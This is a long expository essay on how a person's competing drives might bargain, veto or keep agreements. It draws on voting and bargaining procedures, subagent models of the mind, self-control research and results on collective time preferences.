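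In *An Experimental Study of Voting by Veto*, Sauermann examines a procedure that the economist Dennis Mueller developed. Every member proposes one option, and the group adds the status quo to the list. Then, in random order, each member eliminates one option. Five members produce six options and eliminate five, so the procedure always ends with a decision. Each member can avoid its worst option but may get its second worst. If four drives want long working hours and propose slightly different timetables, the play drive can eliminate only one of those timetables, and another drive may already have eliminated the status quo.

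**Fallback bargaining.** Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour proposed that each party begin by accepting only its first choice, then its first two, and so on, until some option is acceptable to all. Suppose the woman's drives rank five plans for a Sunday:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Desk | Garden | Cinema | Hike | Bed |
| Play | Hike | Cinema | Garden | Bed | Desk |
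| Rest | Bed | Garden | Hike | Cinema | Desk |

When each drive accepts its first three choices, gardening is the only plan on all three lists. With three drives and five strictly ranked plans, the lists always share a plan by the fourth choice at the latest, so no drive gets its worst plan. But a drive may still do worse than under the status quo, and the procedure ignores how strongly it prefers one plan to the next. A dominant drive could also add several superficially different versions of the same plan, which would push an acceptable compromise further down the minority drive's ranking or make an unacceptable plan seem less bad.

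*Compromise by "Multimatum"* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026) presents a procedure for two parties with a continuous range of options. One party proposes a set of options. The other either chooses from that set or replies with a set at least as large, from which the first party must choose.

Suppose work and play are dividing twelve hours, and work proposes any plan with between eight and twelve hours of work. Play can refuse and offer an equally narrow range in its own favor, from zero to four hours of work. Work would then choose four. Work does better by offering everything from six to twelve hours, because play can't gain by refusing and chooses six.

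Echenique and Núñez score an option for each party by the share of all options that the party considers no better. They prove that under fairly general conditions the procedure leads to a compromise, the option whose lower score is highest. No drive has to report how strong its preferences are, so none can gain by exaggerating them, and there is no deadlock because the second offer is final.

A minority drive gives up the protection of the status quo. On the Sunday when rest's ideal is two hours of work and work's ideal is ten, the status quo is none. If any number of hours from zero to twelve is possible, the compromise is six, which is four hours from rest's ideal, compared with two under the status quo. With a veto, rest would have refused anything above four. The compromise also depends on which options count, and rises to eight if she considers only plans with at least four hours of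 work. The procedure works for only two parties, and someone has to enforce the rule about the size of the second set.

### Completeness or independence

The multimatum selects a max-min outcome, one that makes the lower of the two scores as high as possible. A woman could apply a max-min rule directly to her drives' utilities if she could compare them. *Partial Utilitarianism* (Danan, 2022) shows how such a rule reduces consistency.

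Danan starts with individuals whose preferences may be incomplete, which is plausible for drives. Ambition, for instance, may be unable to rank fame against mastery. He then proves that no rule for the whole can, all at once, be complete, satisfy the independence axiom of expected utility, respect unanimous indifference, compare each pair of options on its own, and sometimes prefer one option to another.

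In the proof, a drive with incomplete preferences has several utility functions. Suppose that every drive's functions place the value of moving abroad anywhere from 10 above to 10 below that of staying. The two options are in the same position, so a complete rule has to treat them as equally good. Independence then implies that this tie must persist if the drives' ranges narrow. But every range could narrow to the single figure of 5 above, so that every drive is sure that moving is better, and the whole would still be indifferent. The same argument would apply to every other pair of options.

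Danan therefore describes two kinds of rule. The first gives up completeness and uses a range of weights, like the ranges that left some of the woman's Saturdays unranked. The second gives up independence, scores each option by its least favourable weighting, and always produces a decision.

Suppose the woman gives work a weight between 1/3 and 2/3, and each drive's utility equals the hours it gets. The least favourable weighting puts 2/3 on whichever drive has less time.

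| Hours of work and play | Value with 1/3 on work | Value with 2/3 on work | Max-min score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 (dithering) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 and 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 8 and 4 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| 6 and 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Twelve hours of work ranks above eight under one weighting but not the other, so the incomplete rule leaves those plans unranked. The max-min rule ranks eight hours above twelve, and an even split highest of all. Danan also combines the two rules, so that the whole follows the weightings when they all agree and uses the max-min score only when they don't.

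This helps the play drive when a balanced plan is available. But if the only choice is between dithering and twelve hours of work, both weightings favour work, and play loses its three hours. Using every possible weighting would prevent that, because the score would then be the number of hours the worse-off drive gets. But that rule protects whichever drive has less, so a minority drive with more hours would have to give some up. If play started with nine hours and work with three, an even split would take three hours from play.

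Giving up independence also makes it difficult to settle choices by lot. If the woman can only work all day or play all day, each plan scores 4. A coin toss gives each drive an expected six hours, so it scores 6. But once the coin lands on work, her plan scores only 4, while another toss would score 6. Unless she counts the chance play had in the earlier toss, she will keep wanting to toss again.

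## How vetoes and deadlock appear in human minds

Someone may decide to go to bed at eleven, still think at midnight that this was the right decision, and stay up anyway. Philosophers call acting against one's own judgement akrasia. It looks as if one drive has blocked a change that the rest of the person approved.

In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (2019), Kaj Sotala attributes people's failure to change habits they can see make no sense to disagreement between subagents. People correct most of their mistakes easily. Someone who learns that doing the chores in another order would save time, for example, just changes the order. In Sotala's account, people change their behaviour when the mind as a whole thinks it likely enough that the new behaviour is better, when no heavily weighted subagent blocks it, and when the person has enough slack in their life to try it out. The second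 condition in effect gives heavily weighted subagents a veto that others lack.

### Protectors

Sotala takes these blocking subagents from Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy that Richard Schwartz developed while working with patients who had eating disorders. *Internal Family Systems Expands on Freud* describes how other parts take on protective roles when a vulnerable part of a person gets hurt. "Managers" try to prevent further injury by making the person comply with what others expect and by keeping the hurt part, the "exile", out of consciousness. If the exile's pain comes back anyway, "firefighters" react to it. Sotala adds a planning subagent that looks for the best thing to do, but any protector can overrule it.

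Therapists treat protectors as if they held a veto. In the British Psychological Society's *'These parts will fight to the end to protect you'*, a therapist describes approaching the protectors first, honouring what they do without telling them to stop, and negotiating with them for permission to reach the exile.

The exile is the minority drive here, and the protectors' veto works against it. Under a unanimity rule, the exile would have a veto too. Instead, it can only obstruct by pushing painful memories into consciousness.

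Sotala's main example is Eric, who grows up in a home where it is unsafe to disagree. He develops a protector that makes him agree to whatever people ask. As an adult he says yes too often and has no time for his own needs, but saying no still feels dangerous, so he can't stop. A second protector then forms to keep him away from situations where people might ask him for things. When people ask anyway, a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an excuse that others accept. He keeps saying yes and apologising until people learn not to ask him for anything important.

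Suppose Eric has 20 free hours a week, and every month he takes on new commitments that use up three more of those hours. He runs out of free time in the seventh month. If the second protector halves the requests, he runs out in the fourteenth. The second protector only delays the loss, because no part of him can refuse a request to save his free time. Only one side has a veto, as in the laboratory groups where a single member could block a division.

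A veto guarantees a minimum outcome only if refusing leads back to a state that every drive can accept. When the woman with the pizzas turns down a swap, she keeps the pizza she has. But if Eric doesn't answer a request, he has in effect said no, which the first protector forbids. Giving his need for free time a veto against saying yes wouldn't solve the problem, because every response, including silence, would then be forbidden.

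Sotala thinks that accumulating protectors works tolerably for most people, who also get better at planning around them. It goes wrong under heavy stress or when circumstances change, because one protector can set off another until the person has no room left to plan. People can also re-examine the memories behind a protector. In a hypothetical example, Eric's protector may relax if he realises that he no longer lives in his childhood home.

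A reader of Sotala's earlier *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* recalls that in 2018 a crippling fear and shame suddenly lifted, and they almost completely stopped wanting to watch television, read manga or play video games. This is only one person's recollection, and the reader still doesn't understand the change. But if some play is really protection against fear, a settlement that guarantees four hours of play every Saturday may be serving a want that would disappear along with the fear.

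### The strongest bid

Sotala also draws on a model, taken from work by Redgrave and by McHaffie, of the basal ganglia, a part of the brain that helps to select actions. Only one of several conflicting commands can reach the muscles at a time. In the model, many brain systems send the basal ganglia bids for or against an action. Through looped connections, a successful bid inhibits the others until one action is dominant enough to go ahead. Sotala imagines a diner whose hunger inhibits the threat system, so that he doesn't leap up from the table for no reason. When velociraptors charge in through the window, the threat system's bid surges, suppresses hunger and takes over.

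This differs greatly from a veto, because the weaker drive can lose all its influence. Suppose work starts with a bid of 10 and rest with a bid of 8, and each bid falls by half of the other's final strength. They settle at 8 and 4. If each falls by four fifths of the other's final strength instead, they settle at 10 and 0, although rest's original bid was only a fifth lower.

A protector in this model can block an action only by outbidding it. If rest doubled its bid to 16, it would block work, but work could block rest again by bidding 20. A drive with a real veto would keep its guaranteed minimum however high the others bid.

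Sotala says protectors' bids count heavily because the system puts a high value on avoiding what they fear, and he describes the whole process as an implicit expected-utility calculation. This is a weighted sum again, in which a stronger claim gets more. A minority drive can still gain influence if other subsystems bid for the same action. Sotala suggests that imagining exercise making you strong and healthy may activate subsystems concerned with strength and health, which then add their own bids. Similarly, a woman whose drive to rest keeps losing might rest more if she also thought about how rest helps her heart.

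People can also fail to change out of habit, without any drive objecting. In a 2010 paper that Sotala quotes at length, Redgrave and colleagues distinguish goal-directed control, which compares the likely outcomes of actions, from habitual control, in which a cue triggers a response. Practice and stress both favour habitual control. Chronically stressed rats, for example, keep responding the same way even after the value of the outcome has changed.

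Sotala interprets a stubborn habit as a sign that some subsystems remain unconvinced. Evidence from rats suggests that a person may also keep an old habit when no drive would lose by giving it up. In that case, no drive would be vetoing the change, and bargaining among the drives wouldn't help.

### Minsky's argument against direct control

If the strongest bid suppresses the rest, one drive might in principle control the body indefinitely. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, gave a reason why this doesn't happen. In a passage from *The Society of Mind* that Sotala reproduces, Minsky is trying to concentrate on a problem but getting sleepy. He imagines that a competitor, Professor Challenger, is about to solve it, and an angry wish to frustrate Challenger keeps him working, even though the problem was never the sort that interested Challenger. Minsky describes this as Work exploiting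 Anger to stop Sleep.

Minsky explains why Work needed such a devious trick. If Work could turn off Sleep directly, people would soon wear out their bodies. If it could switch on Anger, they would always be fighting. A species that could switch off hunger or pain would quickly die out. He concludes that evolution must have removed the direct connections, so that no agency can seize and keep control of all the others.

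Minsky's argument supports obstacles, which are weaker than vetoes. In his own story, Work overcame Sleep by finding a way around the obstacle. The argument also protects mainly the drives that keep the body alive, such as hunger, because a person who ignores it dies within weeks. A person can ignore the wish to play and still live to ninety.

Minsky also describes people who try to bribe themselves, for instance by promising themselves free time after they finish a project. They don't always keep the bargain, and then they offer themselves a bigger reward or deceive themselves. John and David's contract had the same weakness once nobody could enforce it.

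### Coercion and burnout

Richard Ngo, who gave the example of Alice, Bob and the cake, describes a more ordinary way for one part of a mind to control another. He thinks most internal conflicts are between emotional parts, and that whichever part sees an advantage in using reasoning against the others will do so.

A man who breaks his diet, for example, may berate himself in what sounds like the voice of his rational side. Ngo points out that rational sides shouldn't be so angry. The criticism may come from a fear of failing, or of looking unattractive, which uses rational-sounding arguments to force other parts to comply. Ngo compares such self-criticism to verbal abuse. He thinks the ideal amount of self-coercion is above zero, but that people coerce themselves far more than they would coerce anyone else, because it is easy to get away with in the short term.

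When self-coercion causes harm, the quickest remedy is often more self-coercion. As a person puts more pressure on themselves to work, they may begin to flinch from any type of work, which Ngo thinks is one way people burn out. Resentment spreads even to plans that all parts of the person's mind would have accepted. People who would happily do a favour if asked nicely often resent it when someone takes the favour for granted, and Ngo thinks parts of a mind react similarly.

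A coerced drive may therefore end up able to block work, but less selectively than with a veto. A veto stops one proposal and leaves everything else as it was, while the flinch also stops work the drive had no objection to and leaves both sides worse off.

Ngo's case rests on experiences that many readers will recognise, but long hours could exhaust a person without one part of the mind coercing another. A real test would compare people who work the same hours but push themselves in different ways.

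### Experiments on putting off a choice

The psychologists Tversky and Shafir argued in *Choice under Conflict* (1992) that people are more likely to defer a decision when the options conflict. UXmatters' *The Nature of Choice Sets and Their Affect on Decision Making* (2011) reports their best-known example, in which 66 percent of people said they would buy a Sony CD player at a good price and 34 percent said they would wait. When people could also buy a more sophisticated and more expensive Aiwa, 27 percent chose each player and 46 percent said they would wait.

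Someone who picks the most valuable option, and who prefers buying a Sony to waiting, should still prefer the Sony to waiting when an Aiwa is also for sale. When people wait instead, it looks like deadlock between a drive to save money and a drive to own something better.

But Wentworth's committee wouldn't wait either. If both drives prefer the Sony to having no player, neither will veto it, whatever else is in the shop. The committee would buy whichever acceptable player it considered first, and would deadlock only when someone offered to swap that player for the other. Vetoes alone don't explain the extra waiting, because the drives would also have to hold out for the player they liked better.

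The effect itself is also in doubt. Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2023) re-examined the published data and ran 40 direct and conceptual replications with 26,703 participants in total. They conclude that no robust link between conflict and deferral has yet emerged. There is also a simpler explanation for the deferral that does occur. In a model by the psychologist Sudeep Bhatia, reported by Medical Xpress (2016), people defer only because they haven't chosen by a certain time.

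Other experiments test directly for incomplete preferences. In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let people pay a small cost to postpone a choice between a lottery and a sure amount of money until a later session. An indifferent person has no reason to pay for a delay, so Danan and Ziegelmeyer took postponement as a sign of indecision and concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete". But a person with complete preferences might also pay to postpone if she expects to know them better by the later session.

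Cettolin and Riedl (2015) make this criticism in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* and use a different design. Each participant picked red or black as a winning colour, then chose 21 times between two urns of 100 balls. Drawing the winning colour paid 15 euros. The first urn went from all red to all black in steps of five balls, while the second always held the same unknown mixture. Participants could also say they were indifferent and leave the choice to chance. Anyone with a single estimate of the unknown mixture should do this at most once, when the urns seem equally good. About half the participants did it several times. This hardly ever happened in a second experiment, where the alternative was a safe payment.

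The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), tested explanations for this pattern. Of the people who showed it, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, and about a third as if they liked to randomise. The rest fitted both explanations. If these shares hold for the first experiment, about a quarter of its participants showed clear signs of incompleteness. But everyone in that experiment wanted the same thing, 15 euros, and was unsure only about the urn, so a person with just one drive could have made the same choices.

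In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (2022), Nielsen and Rigotti report results that are more relevant to conflicting wants. They asked over 1,300 people online to rank gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 if it was and $14 if it wasn't. People could say they didn't know which gamble they preferred, and Nielsen and Rigotti paid them according to what their other answers implied they would choose.

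In the main sample, 39 percent of people said at least once that they couldn't rank a pair, but they said so in only about 3 percent of comparisons. With more complex gambles, 76 percent said so at least once. Among people who were certain how likely a verb was, 36 percent still couldn't rank at least one pair, compared with 43 percent of the others. Most of the indecision therefore seems to come from what people want rather than what they believe. However, it concerned attitudes to risk, and a person can be unsure how much risk to take without having separate drives for safety and adventure.

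Nielsen and Rigotti found far more intransitive choices when they made people choose, and incomplete preferences and indifference could explain about a third of these. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) note in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility* that people were also more consistent when free not to choose in studies by Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues and by Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*.

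Dohmen and Gerasimou gave 308 people in Britain and Germany the same 15 sets of lotteries five times, without feedback, and let them avoid any choice at a small expected cost. By the last round, 57.5 percent chose as if they had a fixed ranking, nearly twice as many as in the first. Participants seldom avoided a choice, mostly when it was hard, and about as often at the end as at the beginning. The experiment doesn't show whether practice helped people discover a ranking they already had or form a new one.

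Inconsistent choices could also be a person's way of sharing time among her drives. A woman who works on some Saturdays and plays on others might be following the kind of lottery that the Nash solution sometimes recommends. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney tested explanations for why people mix their choices in this way, using an experiment preregistered in June 2025. Fewer than 15 percent of observations fitted a real preference for mixtures, while about 75 percent fitted choices that vary at random.

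Two recent papers study indecision within a single person. *Choices without preferences* (2025) works out how someone with incomplete preferences can choose rationally, and uses this to explain several well-known anomalies in behaviour. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) argues that forced choices hide conflict, because they treat an anguished choice as a decisive one. Its model allows a person to be undecided even when she has to answer. It cites interviews in which people had to decide who should receive a kidney, for example a patient with one dependent who would live ten more years or a patient with no dependents who would live twenty. Such a choice is much closer to a conflict of drives than a bet on a dictionary is, but each interview is still one person's account of a hard choice.

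A single agent with gaps in its preferences could produce all the choices, delays and opinions that the experiments record. To detect bargaining, an experimenter would have to change what one drive gets if the person fails to decide. On the dithering Saturday, with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the Nash solution gives play five hours if dithering would give it three, and six hours if dithering would give it four and a half. A woman with one complete ranking of Saturdays would keep the same plan, since she doesn't intend to dither in either case.

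Even a positive result would be open to dispute, because options that nobody wants can influence a choice without any bargaining. In Bhatia's example from Medical Xpress, people are probably indifferent between a week-long cruise in Alaska and one in the Caribbean. If they are also offered a six-day Caribbean cruise at the same price, most of them choose the week in the Caribbean.

### Whether drives are agents

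One critic of subagent models, who worked in computational cognitive neuroscience for about two decades, argues that a human is one agent that switches between loosely ranked goals. On this view, making a strategy takes up most of the brain's higher areas, so they can work on only one strategy at a time. Goals constantly compete for attention, but they don't strategize against each other.

In the same discussion, another participant described someone who was trying to save money but wanted a pizza, and felt tempted to order it quickly, before noticing the cost. This looks like one drive outwitting another, but the critic's account needs only an association: thinking about money has spoiled the prospect of pizza before, so the person feels drawn to order without thinking.

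Others were not convinced, citing the ways people hide their pursuit of status from themselves, and nights when tiredness, dread of tomorrow and the wish for tomorrow to go well all affect a person at once. Both sides accept that drives compete in parallel, but they disagree about how much planning a drive can do by itself. Neither side has much direct evidence.

Another defence of Wentworth's model is that it only describes behaviour, so it doesn't matter whether a committee exists in anyone's head. This is fair, but it makes the model less useful for deciding which drives to protect. Adding a second copy of any member leaves a committee's choices unchanged, so behaviour alone can't show how many drives a person has.

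If the critic is right, the protections that are rules still work. A woman can refuse every change that would leave her less than three hours for play, whether or not anything in her would have objected. The proof that the Nash solution guarantees a minimum share also requires only weights, utilities and a fallback. But the utilities are derived from the gambles each drive would accept, and an association can't consider a gamble, so she would have to choose the numbers herself. Gibbard's theorem applies to a list of criteria as well as to a group of agents, so vetoes would reduce her decisiveness just as much.

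The results that depend on foresight apply less well here. A drive that can't plan won't commit itself to a threat, bluff about its vote or hold out for a better offer, although habit can produce something similar, as it did with the misery that earned afternoons off. Such a drive also can't agree to trade its veto for a gamble, as John and David did. The woman would have to make that trade on its behalf, and nothing would oblige her to get good terms for it.

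In one respect the critic's view makes a minority drive's position worse. If only one goal at a time can use her ability to plan, her drive to play can't block a plan while she is absorbed in planning for work. She could make up for this by reconsidering every large plan in several states, such as after an exhausting week, with friends and on holiday, and adopting it only if she approves each time. If she would independently approve half of all plans in each of these three states, one plan in eight would pass, the same as with three vetoes. She would need to fix the dates of these reviews in advance, since she is unlikely to schedule one for her holiday while absorbed in work.

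## Whether the protection lasts as reflection goes on

Reviews that the woman schedules protect her drive to play only if she holds them when the dates arrive. Likewise, a veto, a contract that waives one, or a bargain over Saturdays works only if she honors it. No court enforces agreements between her drives, and the drive that would gain most from ignoring an agreement may have grown stronger since she made it.

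### What keeps an internal agreement in force

George Ainslie, a psychiatrist who studies self-control, argues that people hold themselves to their resolutions by treating each choice as a precedent. Suppose staying up late is worth 6 to the woman tonight and feeling rested is worth 10 tomorrow. If a delay of *D* days divides a reward's value by 1 + *D*, the rested morning is worth only 5 tonight, so she stays up. But if she expects to repeat tonight's choice for ten nights in all, she compares ten late nights, worth about 17.6, with ten rested mornings, worth about 20.2, and goes to bed. Four nights would be enough to change her choice, but three wouldn't.

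On this account, a lapse is costly because it predicts further lapses. Suppose she has agreed on eight hours of work and four of play each Saturday, and that if she breaks the agreement once, she will stop believing in it and dither on every later Saturday. The work drive can take play's four hours today. From next week it then gets three hours instead of eight. If work values each week at a fraction *δ* of the week before, keeping the agreement is better for it when

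5*δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 4,

that is, when *δ* is at least 4/9. The required patience rises as work's position without an agreement improves:

| Work's hours without an agreement | Work's weekly loss if the agreement collapses | Lowest *δ* at which work keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 hours | 0.44 |
| 6 | 2 hours | 0.67 |
| 7.5 | half an hour | 0.89 |
| 8 or more | none | no value is high enough |

Precedent restrains a dominant drive only while that drive still relies on the agreement. The restraint also depends on what the person counts as a lapse. If she treats the Saturday before a deadline as a special case, she can work that day without expecting to do the same next week. A sharp rule, such as no work after four o'clock, leaves less room for such exceptions than a promise to be reasonable.

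In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo looks for something that would bind an agent even in the last row of the table. If I break my past self's commitments, he asks, what will stop my future self from breaking mine? An agent that trusts its later selves can make many more useful plans, so he thinks loyalty to past selves may be a Schelling point, an arrangement that many agents would settle on independently because it stands out. A work drive that dominates at forty might keep its promise to play because it expects to be the weaker drive at seventy. The argument has less force for a drive that expects to stay dominant.

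Ngo concedes that later selves will be under great pressure to break a promise when the self that made it was badly mistaken and keeping it now requires great sacrifices. One standard defence of keeping such promises comes from functional decision theory, on which an agent should honour a deal if the other side agreed only because it could foresee that the agent would honour it. But an earlier, less capable self usually couldn't foresee whether a later self would keep the promise. Suppose a surgeon promised herself at nineteen never to work at weekends, when she expected a job with long summers. At that age she had no idea what she would have to give up to keep the promise, or whether she would keep it.

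Ngo replies that old wishes are usually easy to honour, because the later self is cleverer and has more resources. This is true of money, since a gift that took 20 percent of her income as a student takes 2 percent once she earns ten times as much. But a promise of four hours takes up a third of a twelve-hour Saturday at any age, so promises about time don't get easier to keep in this way.

Guilt can also enforce an agreement, and it requires no foresight. *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* describes Bob, a vegan who also wants to be a good member of his family, which serves him chicken at Christmas. Whichever preference loses, guilt keeps it in his mind, and he may make amends by donating to an animal charity or being especially warm to his relatives. However, Bob might decide that his family are a disappointment anyway. The guilt would then fade because the losing preference had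 become weaker.

### Early agreements and changed concepts

Ngo's remarks on loyalty are part of his coalitional frame, which he developed to explain why an AI system's many goals might not collapse into a single simple one. The frame treats goals as subagents that understand their situation well enough to protect themselves. They resist change because an agent that abandons a goal won't later want it back. Another goal opposes this resistance by pushing to make the agent's goals more systematic, and bargaining between it and the rest determines how the goals develop. Outside incentives affect each goal's bargaining position and how easily the goals can make binding agreements, but they don't dominate.

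In this frame, the result depends heavily on where the agent starts. A subagent that secures influence early can keep much of it, even if it stays unsophisticated while others become far more intelligent. Ngo gives the example of his childhood goals, which still affect what he does. For the woman, this suggests settling play's share before she becomes an expert at planning for work. But that early period is also when she is most likely to make a mistaken promise that is burdensome to keep.

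Ngo calls the frame speculative. He thinks it plausible that subagents with broad worldviews understand their situation, but less plausible for lower-level subagents, so the frame fits ambition better than tiredness. He also worries about what Robin Hanson calls organisational rot, in which an organisation's divisions lose their separate responsibilities and it works less and less well. Letting every subagent weigh in on every decision makes this more likely. An agent could reorganise its subagents from time to time, but they would have little reason to trust a reorganisation imposed from above. For example, if a woman's work drive redraws the list of her drives every few years, the other drives have little reason to trust the new list.

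Even a promise that she keeps exactly may stop protecting anything. Ngo imagines a medieval theist whose highest goal is for his soul to go to heaven. As he learns more, he concludes that souls, heaven and hell don't exist. He could drop the goal or find a sensible successor to it, such as avoiding torture while he is alive. If the goal were completely fixed, his actions would depend on increasingly convoluted hypotheticals in which God existed after all.

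Suppose the theist had given his piety a veto and a place in a Nash bargain, and that piety cared only about heaven. Once he is certain that nothing he does can affect his soul, no proposal makes piety worse off, so it never uses its veto. No proposal makes it better off either, so guaranteeing it a fraction of its largest possible gain gives it nothing.

This would change completely if he still thought there was one chance in a million that prayer would help his soul. Every gain to piety would then be a million times smaller than if he were certain it would help. The Nash solution doesn't depend on the scale of a drive's utilities, so piety would receive the same share of his time as before. A weighted sum would give it almost no influence. Neither result seems like a good response to what he has learned.

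The original agreement didn't cover the choice of a successor to piety. He used to go to church every evening out of piety. The wish to sing with his neighbours and sit quietly at the end of the day would still need all of those evenings, while the wish to avoid torture would need none. If a dominant drive chose the successor, it could pick the wish to avoid torture and take over the evenings without breaking the agreement.

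### Influence staked on forecasts

Keeping the agreement can also shift influence from one drive to another. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studies two parties with different utilities and beliefs who build a machine to act for both. Each knows what the other believes. Critch proves that a Pareto optimal policy for the machine must evaluate each party's expected utility using that party's own beliefs. It must also multiply each party's weight by the probability that party gave to whatever the machine has since observed.

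In his example, Alice and Bob each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will look red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will look green. An even split gives each of them 20. If Alice gets the whole cake when it looks red and Bob gets it when it looks green, each expects 27. No machine with fixed weights can do this, because it would always split the cake or favour the same person. The weights stay fixed only when the two share beliefs, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

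If the woman's work drive has a weight of 2/3, her play drive has a weight of 1/3, and both have logarithmic utilities, each drive gets hours in proportion to its weight. Every Saturday morning a friend may write to her. The message doesn't affect what an hour is worth to either drive, but play assigns it an 80 percent chance of arriving and work assigns it 40 percent. On the first Saturday no message comes, so each drive's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave to that outcome. Work's weight becomes 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.4 and play's becomes 1/3 × 0.2, or about 0.067, a ratio of six to one. No message comes on the second Saturday either, and multiplying by 0.6 and 0.2 again makes the ratio eighteen to one.

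| Messages so far | Work's weight | Play's weight | Play's time out of 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Saturdays yet | 2/3 | 1/3 | 4 hours |
| None on the first Saturday | 6/7 | 1/7 | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| None on either Saturday | 18/19 | 1/19 | 38 minutes |
| One on each Saturday | 1/3 | 2/3 | 8 hours |

Before the first Saturday, both drives would prefer this arrangement to a fixed division. For that Saturday alone, play values it as much as a guaranteed 4.7 hours and work values it as much as a guaranteed 8.3, a total of 13 hours in a twelve-hour day. But after ten silent Saturdays, play would be down to about a third of a second.

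She could limit the stakes by guaranteeing play three hours. Work would then agree to the first Saturday's bet only if play took at most about 5.3 hours, instead of six, when the friend wrote. The guarantee protects play once the outcome is known, but it rules out bets that both drives would like to make.

Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar, in *The self-unalignment problem*, find the result "somewhat cruel", because a part can lose its values just for having a worse model of the world. They add that if parts have limited capacity to think, those whose values are easy to work out can use more of that capacity for forecasting. An ambition to earn a certain salary would have this advantage over a love of good company. Critch remarks that someone whose motives shifted this way might feel they had found the answer to a moral question. After two silent Saturdays, the woman might believe she had discovered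 that work matters more, though she had learned only that her friend doesn't write much.

Critch's theorem leaves out what each party would get without an agreement, so he doesn't present Pareto optimality as a complete standard for bargains. The parties could also gain by misreporting their beliefs. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), which gives a later version of the theorem, adds that the parties must still be willing to uphold the contract once its bets are settled. A play drive with 38 minutes left has little reason to uphold it. But none of this drift occurs if her drives draw on the same memories and make the same forecasts.

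A related example by Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, doesn't depend on a difference in beliefs. Tom wants as much happiness in the universe as possible, and Eve wants to enjoy her own life soon. Both think the universe is equally likely to support only a limited amount of computation or a vastly larger amount. They agree that Tom will give Eve everything he owns, a million dollars, if the universe turns out to be limited, and that Eve will give Tom 100,000 dollars if it turns out to be vast. Tom accepts because his money could do much more good in a vast universe.

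Dai applies this to a person with a moral parliament. Delegates who care about the far future would trade away their votes in a limited universe for votes in a vast one, as the saving drive did in Garrabrant's bargain across worlds. The best current estimate is that the universe is limited. If the parliament had made such a deal early enough, the other delegates would now control it.

Dai noticed that he still cared about the far future and asked whether he should act as if his delegates had made the deal and stop caring. Updateless decision theory seems to imply that he should, because under it an agent follows the policy that would have been best before it learned the facts. He found this counterintuitive, and in a later post, *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, he allows that someone with Tom's values may reject the argument.

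Banning such trades also has a drawback, since the parliament would then sometimes choose an option even though every delegate considers a particular alternative at least as good. One commenter pointed out that a parliament that decides one action at a time misses worthwhile trades between the present and the future. But one that settles everything at once has trouble when the person changes her mind about ethics.

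Hypothetical deals are more dangerous to a minority drive than real ones, because the drive accepted the terms of a real deal. If the woman lets hypothetical deals bind her, her work drive can claim that her play drive would have agreed, ten years ago, to give up its Saturdays in the very circumstances she now faces.

### Drives with different patience

Two drives may want the same thing and make the same forecasts, yet differ in how much they mind waiting. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove a theorem about groups whose members differ in this way. Each member values a stream of future benefits by multiplying each benefit by a discount factor once for every period of delay, then adding the results. The group combines the members' utilities into a single function that changes smoothly and respects unanimity, meaning that if everyone prefers one stream to another,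 so does the group. If no two members have the same discount factor and the group's choices are time consistent, one member is a dictator. In an early abstract, *Collective Time Preferences*, Jackson and Yariv apply the result to a single decision maker with several "personalities".

Suppose that play and work have equal weights, and that play discounts each day by a factor of 0.5 and work by 0.8. An evening out is worth 10 to each drive on Friday, or 15 on Saturday, when more friends can come. On Thursday, the total value of going on Friday is 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13, and the total value of going on Saturday is 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35, so she plans to wait. When Friday comes, going that night is worth 20 in total and waiting is worth 15 × 1.3 = 19.5. She goes out on Friday, although neither drive's preference between the two nights has changed.

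Using the average discount factor to avoid this would violate unanimity. Suppose one drive cares only about today (a discount factor of 0) and another cares equally about every day (a discount factor of 1), so the average is 0.5. Both prefer benefits of 11, 4 and 16 on three successive days to 10 on each day. The first values the uneven stream at 11 and the even one at 10, and the second values them at 31 and 30. But at a discount factor of 0.5, the uneven stream is worth 17 and the even one 17.5, so she would choose the even one.

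Jackson and Yariv also show that if a person adds up the utilities of many drives, with discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, she will divide a reward's value by one plus the delay. The woman in the bedtime example stayed up late because she discounted this way, so her broken resolutions could come from giving weight to several drives that are each consistent over time.

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, object that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency combines two conditions: that delaying two options equally never changes which is better, and that the group evaluates the future in the same way whatever the date. If the group gives up the second condition, it can stick to its plans without a dictator, provided that it multiplies each member's weight by that member's discount factor each period.

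By Friday, the woman's two drives would have weights in the ratio 0.5 to 0.8. Going out that night is worth 13 and waiting is worth 13.35, just as on Thursday, so she waits. But play's share of the weight has fallen from 50 percent to 38. After five days it is 9 percent, and after ten it is less than 1. She either breaks plans she made with equal weights or keeps them by letting the impatient drive lose almost all its weight.

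Millner and Heal think the fading is often fair. They imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who split an inheritance at sixty. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. A planner who looked only at the future would return ten years later, see Ada with less, and take some of Bertha's savings to make the two more equal. Most people would say Ada has already had her share.

The comparison fits a drive that received the early benefits. But in the woman's case, play got nothing on Friday and still lost weight, because the weights depend on the date, not on what each drive has received. Millner and Heal themselves find equal treatment at every date more realistic where different people take part at different times, as when each generation decides how much oil to extract. Someone who sees her seventy-year-old self as a successor with its own drives might make the same exception.

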